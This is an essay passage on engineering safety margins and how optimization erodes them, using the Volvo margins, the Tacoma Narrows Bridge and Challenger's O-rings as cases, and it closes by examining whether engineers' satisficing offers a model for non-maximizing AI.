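A finished product often exceeds its requirements by more than anyone intended. At Volvo, Eckert and colleagues found that different groups added margins without telling one another how much or why. Requirements engineers added some because customers overload their trucks or use them in ways the company hasn't foreseen. Designers received the resulting figures as targets and added more of their own. "You are more or less stupid if you don't perform overdesign initially", one engineer said. Designers expected neighbouring parts to change and wanted to avoid having to redesign theirs.

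Suppose a bracket will carry 10 kN in normal use. The requirements engineer adds 20% for overloaded trucks, the designer adds 20% in case an adjacent part gets heavier, and a production engineer adds 10% for variation in manufacturing. The bracket ends up with a strength of 15.8 kN, 58% more than the normal load, although nobody chose that total. If two of the margins cover the same risk, the company pays for that protection twice.

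Sharing parts between models adds still more margin. Volvo uses two sizes of cooling fan across its trucks, and in one case the designers calculated that they needed a 63-centimetre fan, but the next suitable size was 68. They calculate for the worst conditions, such as a heavily loaded truck climbing hills in great heat, so a truck driven only on cool, flat roads has a much larger fan than it needs. A special fan for each truck would save some weight, but the cost of developing and making it would outweigh the saving.

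In *Design margins* (2019), Eckert, Isaksson and Earl divide a margin into a buffer, which covers uncertainty, and an excess, which is the capacity left over. The division can change during a project. If a test shows that the load on a bracket will never exceed 12 kN, some of the buffer becomes excess, and designers can use it for something else. Volvo's trucks needed only about two-thirds of the connection slots in a new wiring harness. The company deliberately included the rest for future equipment such as hybrid drives.

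Other margins seem to have no purpose. Jones, Eckert and Gericke used interviews and project documents to investigate a hospital whose upgraded boilers had far too much capacity. They concluded that people had probably added margins out of habit, without considering whether each one applied.

Stacked margins make it risky to infer a designer's method from the finished product. Each of the bracket's designers may have worked carefully to a target that already included someone else's margin, even though the result, 58% stronger than necessary, looks like the first design that passed. Volvo's production engineers later look for such surplus and remove it to cut costs. The designers of the next truck may then have to replace a part they could otherwise have kept.

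### Routine and novel design

The evidence that engineers stop at good enough is strongest in routine design. Volvo's designers are under considerable pressure to reuse parts, so they begin by checking whether an existing part can meet the new requirements. If a truck needs more cooling, they first try running the existing pump faster, because a new pump casting takes a long time to obtain. If the existing pump meets the requirements, they keep it and don't ask whether a new one would be better.

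That choice is satisficing for the pump, but it may be closer to maximizing for the company, since a slightly better pump could easily cost more in tools, tests and delays than it would save. Designers doing routine work can also stop early because their standards contain the results of earlier work, including the long experience behind the partial factors in building codes.

In novel design, engineers seem to satisfice when they choose a concept and to come much closer to maximizing when they refine it. The electronics engineers kept their first workable idea even though the circuit was new to them. NASA's engineers, who were already designing a spacecraft, paid tens of thousands of dollars to remove a pound. The evidence for this pattern comes from few studies, and there are exceptions. Makers of jet engine components develop several alternatives in parallel when they want to be ready for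 future engines. Comparing whole concepts is expensive, but a poor concept can limit all the design work that follows.

Novel designs can also make a specification obsolete. Engineers spent decades establishing that an airframe should be stable, and took it for granted for decades more. Then automatic controls became quick enough to keep an unstable aircraft steady. Fighter designers now make the airframe unstable on purpose so that the aircraft responds faster. Vincenti notes that the aircraft still feels stable to its pilot.

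## How optimization removes safety margins

Engineers who refine a design with an optimizer usually keep the margins that a rule requires. A safety factor of 1.5 goes into the problem as a constraint, so the program can remove weight without breaching it. But the program can also remove margins that nobody wrote down, such as the extra steel in the 12-millimetre rod. The rod was an easy case because it could fail in only one way. A post that supports a load can fail in two ways, and optimizing it can make both occur at the same load.

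### A post that can crush or buckle

Suppose the workshop builds a platform on square steel tubes, each 3 metres tall and carrying 300 kN. The steel crushes at a stress of 250 newtons per square millimetre, so each post needs a cross-section of at least 1,200 square millimetres. A post can also buckle, which means that it suddenly bows sideways. For a thin-walled tube with steel area A, width b and height L, the two failure loads are roughly

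$$P_{\text{crush}} = 250\,A, \qquad P_{\text{buckle}} = \frac{\pi^2 E\, A\, b^2}{6L^2}$$

where E, the stiffness of steel, is about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre.

The owner asks for the lightest posts that will hold and, among those, the slimmest. The optimizer cuts the steel's cross-section to 1,200 square millimetres. It then narrows the tube, thickening the walls to keep the same area, until the buckling load has also fallen to 300 kN, at a width of about 83 millimetres.

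Both formulas assume a perfectly straight post, and real posts are slightly bowed. The load bends a bowed post further, and at half the buckling load the bow has doubled. Bending squeezes the steel on the inside of the curve, which therefore starts to crush before the average stress reaches 250. Ayrton and Perry turned this into an equation, usually known as the Perry formula:

$$(1 - x)(1 - s\,x) = e\,x$$

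Here x is the post's failure load divided by its crushing load, s is the crushing load divided by the buckling load, and e measures the imperfection. For this tube, e is about three times the bow divided by the width.

The optimized post has equal crushing and buckling loads, so s is 1. A brace at mid-height would halve the length free to bow and quadruple the buckling load, lowering s to 0.25.

| Bow in the post | e | Strength lost without the brace (s = 1) | Strength lost with the brace (s = 0.25) |
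|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 mm | 0.01 | 10% | 1% |
| 2.8 mm | 0.1 | 27% | 11% |

A bow of 2.8 millimetres, less than a thousandth of the post's height, reduces the unbraced post's failure load from 300 kN to 219 kN, a loss of 27%. A bow one-tenth that size still causes a loss of 10%. When s is 1, the formula becomes (1 − x)² = ex, so for small imperfections the fraction of strength lost is about the square root of e. When s is far enough below 1 that buckling is not a concern, the loss is about e/(1 − s), which shrinks in proportion to the bow.

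The optimizer left out the brace because it added cost without increasing the calculated strength. In the model, the post crushes at 300 kN with or without a brace. The brace only protects against a bow in the post, which the optimization problem didn't include.

Engineers who follow a design code don't build such posts, because the code's strength formula for columns already allows for a bow. According to Lokkas, the Ayrton-Perry equation is the basis of the column curves in two British codes, BS 449 and BS 5950.

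### Thompson and Hunt's warning

In 1974 the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt argued that optimization tends to produce structures like the unbraced post, which engineers call imperfection-sensitive because small flaws greatly reduce their strength. If a structure has strength to spare against one kind of failure, the program removes the extra material to save weight. It continues until several kinds of failure happen at the same load, where they can reinforce one another. Thompson and Hunt later wrote about the subject for philosophers in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design*, an article in the journal Synthese.

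A lattice column is a mast built from many thin bars. The whole mast can bow, or a single bar can buckle between its joints. In *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis cite earlier work among the evidence that such columns are very sensitive to imperfections when both happen at about the same load. Similarly, in a stiffened plate, which is a thin sheet with ribs, the sheet can wrinkle between the ribs or the whole panel can bow. If the two buckling loads are far apart, the panel can keep carrying load after it buckles, but as they get closer, the buckled panel becomes highly unstable.

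Laboratory tests support the point about panels. For *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels they had designed with optimization software, which calculated buckling loads using a simple linear theory. The final collapse of every panel involved significant interaction between different kinds of buckling.

Optimized trusses can have many more ways to fail at the same load. In the trusses that Peek and Triantafyllidis analysed, all the compressed bars reach their buckling loads at the same moment, so a truss has as many potentially interacting kinds of buckling as it has compressed bars. Even without optimization, a plain thin-walled cylinder compressed from its ends has many kinds of buckling at about the same load, and imperfections can reduce its strength by a factor of five or more.

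The standard cautionary example is a lattice dome in Bucharest, 307 feet (94 metres) across, which collapsed in 1963. The collapse is good evidence that lattice structures can fall far short of their calculated strength, but weak evidence that optimization is to blame. Peek and Triantafyllidis report that the dome failed at about 40% of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome. But *Membrane Forces and Buckling in Reticulated Shells* (1965) gives a buckling load about a fifth of what the designers had expected, and within 10% of the load at which the dome failed. On that account, the dome fell short of its expected strength largely because the designers' calculation was wrong. Neither account shows that anybody had optimized the dome.

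### Putting the danger into the problem

The natural reply to Thompson and Hunt is to keep optimizing but include imperfections in the calculation. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, did this for a column fixed at its foot and free at the top. They call it naive to check only the crushing and buckling loads of a perfect column. Their design variables are the column's width and the strength of its steel, and the cost is the strength multiplied by the volume. When they minimized cost and imperfection sensitivity together, the optimal design always used the weakest steel allowed, which made the column as stocky as possible.

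Under the cost formula, a wide column of weak steel costs the same as a slim column of strong steel with the same crushing load. The naive method therefore ranks the two equally, although the wide column is far less sensitive.

Engineers can also treat imperfections as random. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures*, a paper of 1989, did so for a column resting on an elastic foundation, and the imperfections significantly changed the best design. This is a form of reliability-based design optimization, which also covers the method Sapin and colleagues used for their satellites. In the usual form, which Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, set out, the program solves

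$$\text{minimize the average cost} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure}) \le p$$

where p is the highest probability of failure the designer will accept.

*Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory* (Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for three beams under uncertain loads, made with and without a limit on the probability of failure. In topology optimization, a program starts with a solid block and determines where to keep material and where to leave holes. The L-shaped beam fails when its stress gets too high, and the other two fail when they deform too much.

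| Beam | Space filled, without the limit | Failure, without the limit | Space filled, with the limit | Failure, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped | 26% | 1.58% | 28% | 0.12% |
| Rectangular | 31% | 16% | 65% | 0.9% |
| Three-dimensional | 19% | 4.7% | 23% | 1.2% |

When optimized without a limit on failure, the L-shaped beam failed about 13 times as often as it did with one, although it used nearly as much material. The safer version has extra slanting bars near the inner corner, where stress concentrates. Optimizing without a limit on failure can therefore miss a much safer design that needs only slightly more material. This doesn't hold for every structure, since the rectangular beam needed more than twice as much material to become reliable.

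The program that designed the less reliable beams accounted for varying loads by minimizing a combination of material and average flexibility over many random loads. An average gives little information about rare overloads, so the program could still save material by making those overloads more dangerous.

A limit on the probability of failure also ignores how severe the failure is. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that it treats a load 0.01 kN above a structure's strength the same as one 100 kN above it. If a design that collapses completely is slightly cheaper than one that only sags, and both fail once in a thousand cases, the program will select the one that collapses. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend limiting the average of the worst outcomes instead. For example, the designer could require that the average of the highest 0.1% of loads not exceed the structure's strength, so that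 a few enormous overloads would count for more than many slight ones.

Research on buckling followed a similar sequence. Engineers added buckling limits to topology optimization, and *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) observed that several kinds of buckling then converged on the same load. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) explains that such limits don't control how sensitive the structure is to imperfections. It adds constraints on how the structure behaves just after it buckles, which reduce this sensitivity.

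It also isn't always obvious which imperfections to include. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) optimizes a ring-stiffened cylinder and allows for two wavy patterns in its wall. These patterns, with 2 and 14 waves around the circumference, were the most dangerous for the initial design. Other patterns could become more dangerous as the optimizer changes the cylinder, and the paper says that a finer study would update the patterns at every step. It uses cautious proportions from a British standard to keep the stiffening rings from tipping over sideways. This is sensible, since a fixed rule can protect against a failure that the program doesn't calculate.

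### The optimizer's curse

An optimizer can lose a safety margin even when its model leaves nothing out and is right on average, if its estimates contain random errors. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose ten brackets can each bear 15 kN, and a calculation estimates the strength of each with a standard error of 10%. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 15% too high on average, so the bracket selected as strongest will appear to bear about 17.3 kN. With 1,000 equally strong brackets, the highest estimate would be about 32% too high.

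The overstatement does no harm if the designer uses the winning bracket unchanged, because it is as strong as the rest. But a designer who needs a strength of 15 kN, to carry a load of 10 kN with a safety factor of 1.5, may see the computed 17.3 kN and trim away the apparent surplus.

| Brackets compared | Winner's strength overstated by | Real strength after trimming to 15 kN on paper | Real safety factor |
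|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 13.8 kN | 1.38 |
| 10 | 15% | 13.0 kN | 1.30 |
| 100 | 25% | 12.0 kN | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 32% | 11.3 kN | 1.13 |

The calculation hasn't become any less accurate between the first row and the last. The designer has only looked at more brackets.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof. The chosen design has an estimate at least as high as the truly best design's, or the designer wouldn't have chosen it, and a true value no higher than the best design's. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best design's error. The best design's error averages zero, so the chosen design's error averages zero or more.

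The winner's strength is overstated most when the designs are equally good. When they differ a lot, the best one tends to win on merit and its error matters less. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options, but a mistake made the overstatement look too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. If three designs are 10% apart in strength and the error is also 10%, the winner is overstated by 5.4% on average, rather than the 2.2% in the original paper. If they are 30% apart, the overstatement is only 0.7%. Errors that all the designs share also matter less. If the calculation assumes steel that is 5% too strong for every bracket, all the estimates are too high, but the mistake doesn't help any one bracket win.

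Satisficing reduces the curse but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an engineer examines brackets that can all actually bear 15 kN and accepts the first one estimated to bear at least 15 kN. The accepted estimate will be about 8% too high on average, regardless of how many brackets the supplier offers. If the engineer requires an estimate of at least 18 kN, the search will take much longer and the accepted estimate will be about 24% too high on average, similar to the highest estimate among 100 brackets. A high threshold selects for overestimates, as choosing the highest estimate does.

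Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the designer expected before making the calculation. If the true strengths of such brackets typically vary by 5% around 15 kN and the calculation errs by 10%, only a fifth of any difference from 15 deserves belief:

$$15 + \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 10^2}\,(17.3 - 15) \approx 15.5 \text{ kN}$$

With estimates corrected in this way, the winner is no longer overstated on average. Ben-Haim objects that designers may not know the figures of 5% and 10%. He proposes setting a required strength and choosing the bracket that could miss its estimate by the largest multiple of its usual error and still meet the requirement. If the requirement is 12 kN, a bracket estimated at 16 kN with an error of about 1 is better than one estimated at 18 kN with an error of about 3, because the first can be wrong by four times its usual error and the second by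 only twice. He calls this robust-satisficing because it satisfices on strength, although it maximizes robustness. Designers still need some idea of how the errors compare.

A test on aircraft wings shows how serious selection for errors can be in a large search. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used optimizers to search for wings with high lift for their drag. A full airflow simulation takes about 30 hours on one processor core, so the optimizers could also use a model that predicts the result in about a second. The model was trained only on wings whose simulations had succeeded, and it often predicted excellent scores for wings on which the simulation failed.

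One optimizer ranked wings with the fast model alone and ran the full simulation on the top 32. In ten separate runs at the lowest of three lift settings, none of the 320 full simulations gave a usable result. According to Yang and colleagues, a wing whose failure the fast model misses ranks well in such a search because the failure does not lower its score.

Another optimizer used each full simulation to correct its later proposals. At the lowest setting, it produced a usable wing in six of ten runs. At the middle setting, it produced one in all ten, while the search without feedback did so in four. The wings from the optimizer with feedback scored almost as well (33.0 against 33.2). A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing wouldn't fly, since many failures occurred when the software couldn't divide the surrounding air into cells. Even so, the search without feedback had picked the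 wings that the fast model was most wrong about.

### What an optimizer leaves alone

In general, an optimizer removes any margin it can reduce without worsening the score or breaking a constraint. The owner's 300 kN requirement protected the post's strength against crushing, but nothing in the model protected the gap between its buckling load and its crushing load, so the program reduced that gap to make the post slimmer.

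This rule has exceptions, because optimization removes a margin that isn't counted in the score only if doing so improves the score. If the owner also wants a platform that hardly sways, the limit on sway may require posts so wide that they are in no danger of buckling. Stock sizes have a similar effect, as with Volvo's cooling fans.

To remove a safety margin, the program must also be able to change whatever provides it. It can't weaken a brace that the architect has fixed in place, and a search that stops early may leave extra material that a longer search would remove. A more powerful optimizer can therefore produce a more dangerous structure from the same flawed model.

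Some margins survive optimization because the model is overly conservative, as with the hidden safety in design codes. These margins are less secure when the model is more conservative for some designs than for others, because optimization then favours the designs for which the model is least conservative.

Removing a margin that a model doesn't value can also be purely beneficial. The hospital with far too much boiler capacity would have saved money by optimizing its boilers. But a model that assigns no value to the spare boiler capacity or to the post's resistance to a small bow treats both as waste, so an engineer has to know which one provides protection.

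## Margins that were misread or used up

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, left out stiffness that was unnecessary according to his theory. The bridge met the usual requirements for its type and opened on 1 July 1940. Four months later it fell in a wind far weaker than the one it was designed for.

### A motion missing from the requirements

The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had planned to stiffen the deck with trusses 25 feet (7.6 metres) deep. The federal Public Works Administration agreed to pay 45% of the cost, but only if the state hired a more prominent consultant, and the state chose Moisseiff. He replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep and told the agency that his changes would cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million, according to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT).

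Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, according to which a suspension bridge stays steady mainly because of the weight of its deck and cables. American designers had used the theory since 1909 to build longer and lighter bridges, and Moisseiff took it further than anyone before him.

| Bridge | Completed | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Width | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
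| Golden Gate | 1937 | 1,280 m | 7.6 m | 27 m | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 701 m | 3.4 m | 23 m | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 853 m | 2.4 m | 12 m | 350 | 72 |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was designed for a wind of 120 miles per hour, according to Cheruku (2018) in *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie*. It fell at about 42. The steady push of wind grows with the square of its speed, so the push that morning was only about an eighth of the design value. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) investigated for the federal government. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, they found the bridge well designed for all the static forces that engineers usually considered, but added that the criteria for static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces" (reprinted in Griggs, 2022).

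Early on 7 November the deck was rising and falling in waves, about 37 times a minute. Around 10 a.m. it began to twist instead, eventually tilting up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour after the twisting began, most of the main span fell into the water.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the air and the structure together and found that resonance, the explanation given in many textbooks, accounts for the deck's vertical waves but not its twisting. Resonance would require the wind to shed vortices (small whirls of air) from the deck at a steady rhythm that matched the bridge's own. Vortices would have left a motionless deck about once a second, but the deck twisted back and forth about once every four or five seconds.

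The twisting was flutter, a motion that feeds itself. As the deck turns, it changes the airflow around it, and the new vortices push it further in the direction it is already moving. The structure also loses some energy to friction in each cycle. Above a critical wind speed it gains more than it loses, so every twist is larger than the last. For a deck of this shape, the critical speed is roughly

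$$U_c \approx 4 f B$$

where f is the frequency at which the deck naturally twists and B is its width. With 0.19 twists a second and a width of 12 metres, the critical speed is about 9 metres per second, half the wind speed on the day.

The formula doesn't include the strength of the steel, so girders made of steel twice as strong but no stiffer would have doubled the safety factor against a steady load, and the bridge would still have begun to flutter at the same wind speed. Moisseiff would have needed a deck whose frequency multiplied by its width was six times as large to raise the critical speed to the design wind of 54 metres per second.

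Researchers still disagree about what started the twisting that morning. The deck had sometimes stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour (16 metres per second), well above the calculated critical speed. Ammann and colleagues thought a slipping cable band at mid-span probably set it off. *Sudden lateral asymmetry and torsional oscillations in the original Tacoma suspension bridge* also places the start of the twisting just after a tie there came loose. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, offer a structural explanation, in which large vertical waves can turn into twisting without any action by the wind.

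Song and colleagues tested that idea by switching off the wind partway through a simulation, and the twisting stopped growing. When they kept the wind but prevented vertical movement, the deck still began to twist violently. This is good evidence that the wind drove the twisting. However, the simulation left out friction in the structure, so it may overstate how fast the motion grew.

Between 1818 and 1889, storms destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges in Europe and the United States. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, the engineering professor J. K. Finch reviewed this record and wrote that such difficulties were not new but "had simply been forgotten", according to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*. Eldridge's deep trusses would have provided a margin against flutter, and engineers who have studied his design believe it would have survived.

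### Eroded seals and a factor of three

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved so much during construction that workers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Griggs writes that nobody took the galloping to mean the bridge was unsafe. NASA had a comparable warning about the Space Shuttle, and its officials interpreted it as evidence of a safety factor.

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. After several flights, engineers found that gas had eroded some of the rings or blown past them. On a flight in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. A year later, while deciding whether Challenger was safe to launch, officials cited these figures as "a safety factor of three". On 28 January 1986, a booster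 joint leaked and Challenger, carrying seven people, broke up.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares the shuttle's O-rings to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands. The O-rings were not designed to erode. In Feynman's view, the erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and nobody could infer safety from it.

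Engineers design certain spacecraft heat shields to burn off gradually. If they know how fast this happens in the worst conditions, a shield three times as thick as the expected loss has a real safety factor of three. NASA did not know how fast its seals would erode in the worst conditions, because erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint for reasons nobody understood.

Engineers had a mathematical model of the erosion, but they had fitted it to data without understanding the cause. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve, so a ring predicted to lose a third of its radius could lose two-thirds. A further error of 50% would bring the erosion to the depth at which the test ring failed. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the joint's putty. Gas had blown past rings that had not eroded through, so a ring might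 also fail well before its erosion reached the test ring's depth.

Officials also pointed to the 24 earlier flights that had come back safely. But if the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100 on each flight, 24 straight successes would still happen 79% of the time. The record therefore did little to help decide between the working engineers' estimates of around 1 in 100 and management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Yet the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that management never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the Shuttle until the problem was solved.

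The Shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman found the same drift in their certification rules. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run for twice the time being certified. It later applied the rule to separate components. Then turbine blades in one fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for those blades. A limit of about 690 seconds would have kept the factor of two. Later experiments found cracks after 1,150 seconds, so the actual factor against cracking was about 0.84.

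NASA's defence was that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and no blade had broken. This change of definition restored the margin on paper but left the blades as they were. Feynman conceded that flying with cracks might be safe if they always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

### Bridges that fail every thirty years

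The engine rule weakened over a few years. In a 1977 study of large metal bridges, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described a similar but slower process. Designers introduce a new type of bridge cautiously. As the type becomes more common, they build longer and lighter versions and forget the limits within which the original method was valid. Eventually an effect that was negligible in smaller bridges becomes decisive. Sibly and Walker write that a designer "simply extended the design method once too often" (quoted by the engineer and historian Henry Petroski in American Scientist, 2004).

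They also noticed that the major failures came about thirty years apart:

| Bridge | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 |

Sibly and Walker admitted that the interval might be a coincidence but suggested that each generation of engineers may fail to pass on what it knows to the next.

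The regular spacing could result from how the five cases were chosen. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that all three land within 18 months of perfectly even spacing is about 1 in 11,000. That figure applies only if somebody chose the five cases before looking at their dates. Many other bridges failed in those years, including the suspension bridges at Angers in France in 1850 and Niagara-Clifton in 1889. With 50 failures to choose from, the chance of finding three that fit this closely rises to about one in three.

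Petroski provided a better test in the early 1990s, when he suggested that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed one, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. In 2004 he proposed counting two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which their owners had closed because they swayed. Two years later, in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), he asked whether the real failure might still be overdue. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover magazine that it might be within the range. If both a closure in 2000 and the collapse of a different type of bridge in 2007 can confirm the forecast, it is hard to see what would have refuted it. Petroski named 2030 as the next test.

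The explanation doesn't depend on the interval, and it fits some cases well. An inspector passed the Dee Bridge, the longest of its type, largely because many similar bridges seemed to be working. The explanation also fits the footbridges. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had safely ignored this force for years. On the new bridges, the rhythm of the pushing matched the deck's natural sway. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

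The Tay Bridge fits this pattern less well, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before. It was a case of ordinary poor work. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained.

Extending a proven method can be reasonable. Deflection theory saved hundreds of tons of steel on a single bridge, and engineers still use it, alongside checks for flutter. But a long run of successes shows only that the effects left out of the method were small in the structures already built. Code committees that relaxed their partial factors after ten uneventful years had the same weak evidence.

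### Safeguards around a specification

Engineers don't rely on a list of requirements alone, because it may be missing one. They also break structures on purpose, as Airbus did with the A380's wing, but a test reveals only weaknesses to the loads applied. If engineers had piled weights on the Tacoma deck, the deck would have passed. The builders of the Solferino footbridge tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to expose dangerous movement, but it still swayed on opening day.

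The order of testing also matters. Feynman describes how engine makers usually work up from materials to the whole engine, so that they find most faults while these are cheap to fix. The pyramid of tests for the A380's wing followed the same order. NASA had the Shuttle's main engine designed and assembled all at once. When blades cracked, engineers had to find the cause on complete engines, where a simple fix could mean redesigning everything around the part.

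Redundancy, a second way to carry the load, can help even when nobody has foreseen the cause of failure. The Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia lacked it. In 1967 a single link in one of its suspension chains broke, and the main spans and towers fell within about a minute, killing 46 people. The crack had grown through forms of corrosion that engineers didn't know could affect such bridges when this one was designed in 1927, according to the federal findings quoted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*. A chain able to survive the loss of one link might have saved the bridge.

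Redundant parts are less useful if the same event overloads them all. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge hung from more than a hundred hangers. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2025) simulated the collapse and found that the first hanger broke at a stress of 1,403 megapascals, above its strength of about 1,250. The stress in the neighbouring hangers then reached 1,296 and 1,530 megapascals, so they broke too.

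An independent reviewer can notice a requirement that the designers forgot, provided the reviewer doesn't share their assumptions. At Tacoma, the outside expert removed the trusses from the design. Ammann and colleagues still judged that the agencies funding the bridge were entirely justified in trusting the consultants' experience and reputation. NASA's management put the chance of a Shuttle main engine failing at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

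After a failure, engineers add the missing requirement. Designers made truss bridges resist much stronger winds after the Tay disaster. The bridge that replaced Galloping Gertie in 1950 has open trusses 10 metres deep and gratings in the deck that let the wind through. The US government now requires a wind-tunnel test of a model for every bridge built with federal money. These tests protect later bridges against flutter, but not against causes of failure that the requirements don't yet cover.

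Engineers may also relax a requirement as they learn more. The 2025 study of Tacoma's flutter proposes that design codes allow a limited amount of it. In its tests and simulations, the twisting grew gradually with wind speed instead of becoming uncontrollable at once, so designers could strengthen the hangers and accept some motion. Like the argument about the O-rings, this proposal treats something designers have tried to prevent as tolerable up to a point. But the limit would be part of the design from the start, and the simulated twisting came within 10% of the wind-tunnel measurements. NASA had nothing comparable for its seals. The study acknowledges, however, that researchers still debate what triggered the flutter at Tacoma.

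## The argument from engineering practice to AI

People who hope for AI that is powerful but doesn't maximize can point to engineers, who often settle for good enough and still build things that work. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Engineers solve hard and valuable problems.
2. They do it by meeting constraints, not by maximizing.
3. That is why their work rarely takes harmful extreme forms.
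4. People can specify and check the problems they want AI to solve in the same way.
5. An AI can adopt this way of working and keep it.

If all five are true, an AI could do work as hard as designing an airliner without the dangers of maximizing.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise that engineers solve hard problems, sometimes at the first attempt. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes former colleagues who built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground but not in the sun's atmosphere, where it worked the first time. The argument's other four premises are more doubtful.

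### How much search a specification requires

The evidence on how engineers work only partly supports the second premise. Engineers often keep the first concept that works, but many then reduce weight or fuel consumption as far as they can. Even engineers who never maximized anything would have to find a design that meets the specification, and if such designs are rare, finding one takes a powerful search.

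Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure what a search achieves. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and compare them with all possible outcomes. The measure is the number of times the full range has to be halved to get down to that share, and each halving is one bit:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

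In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits of optimisation, because only two of the eight are at least that good.

For someone who only wants to meet a specification, the outcomes to count are those that pass. Four of the five rods in the workshop's storeroom can hold the machine, so picking one that holds takes about a third of a bit of selection. Picking the lightest one that holds takes 2.3 bits, so the satisficer needs less selection here. A comment in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* gives a hypothetical problem that is even easier, in which half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. Finding one of those takes one bit, and another hundred bits would barely raise the score.

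Now suppose that only one candidate in a trillion is feasible. Finding it takes

$$\log_2 10^{12} \approx 40 \text{ bits}$$

even though nobody has asked for the best of anything. Forty yes-or-no requirements are enough to make a target that small, if half of all candidates meet each requirement and meeting one doesn't make another more likely.

Biochemists have measured a real target of about this size. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, started with 6 trillion proteins, each containing 80 random amino acids, and looked for ones that bind to ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. They found four, which is one in 1.5 trillion, or about 40 bits. Szostak gave the magazine ASBMB Today a higher estimate of about one in 100 billion, or 37 bits, presumably because the procedure misses some.

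Bits measure how rare an acceptable outcome is, not how much work it takes to find one. If a designer can settle each of the forty requirements without disturbing the others, the search takes an average of 80 tries, two per requirement, instead of a trillion. Engineers gain a great deal by splitting problems into parts this way. They also start from designs that nearly work. A target met by one in a trillion random shapes might be met by one in three of an experienced engineer's first drafts, which corresponds to less than two bits.

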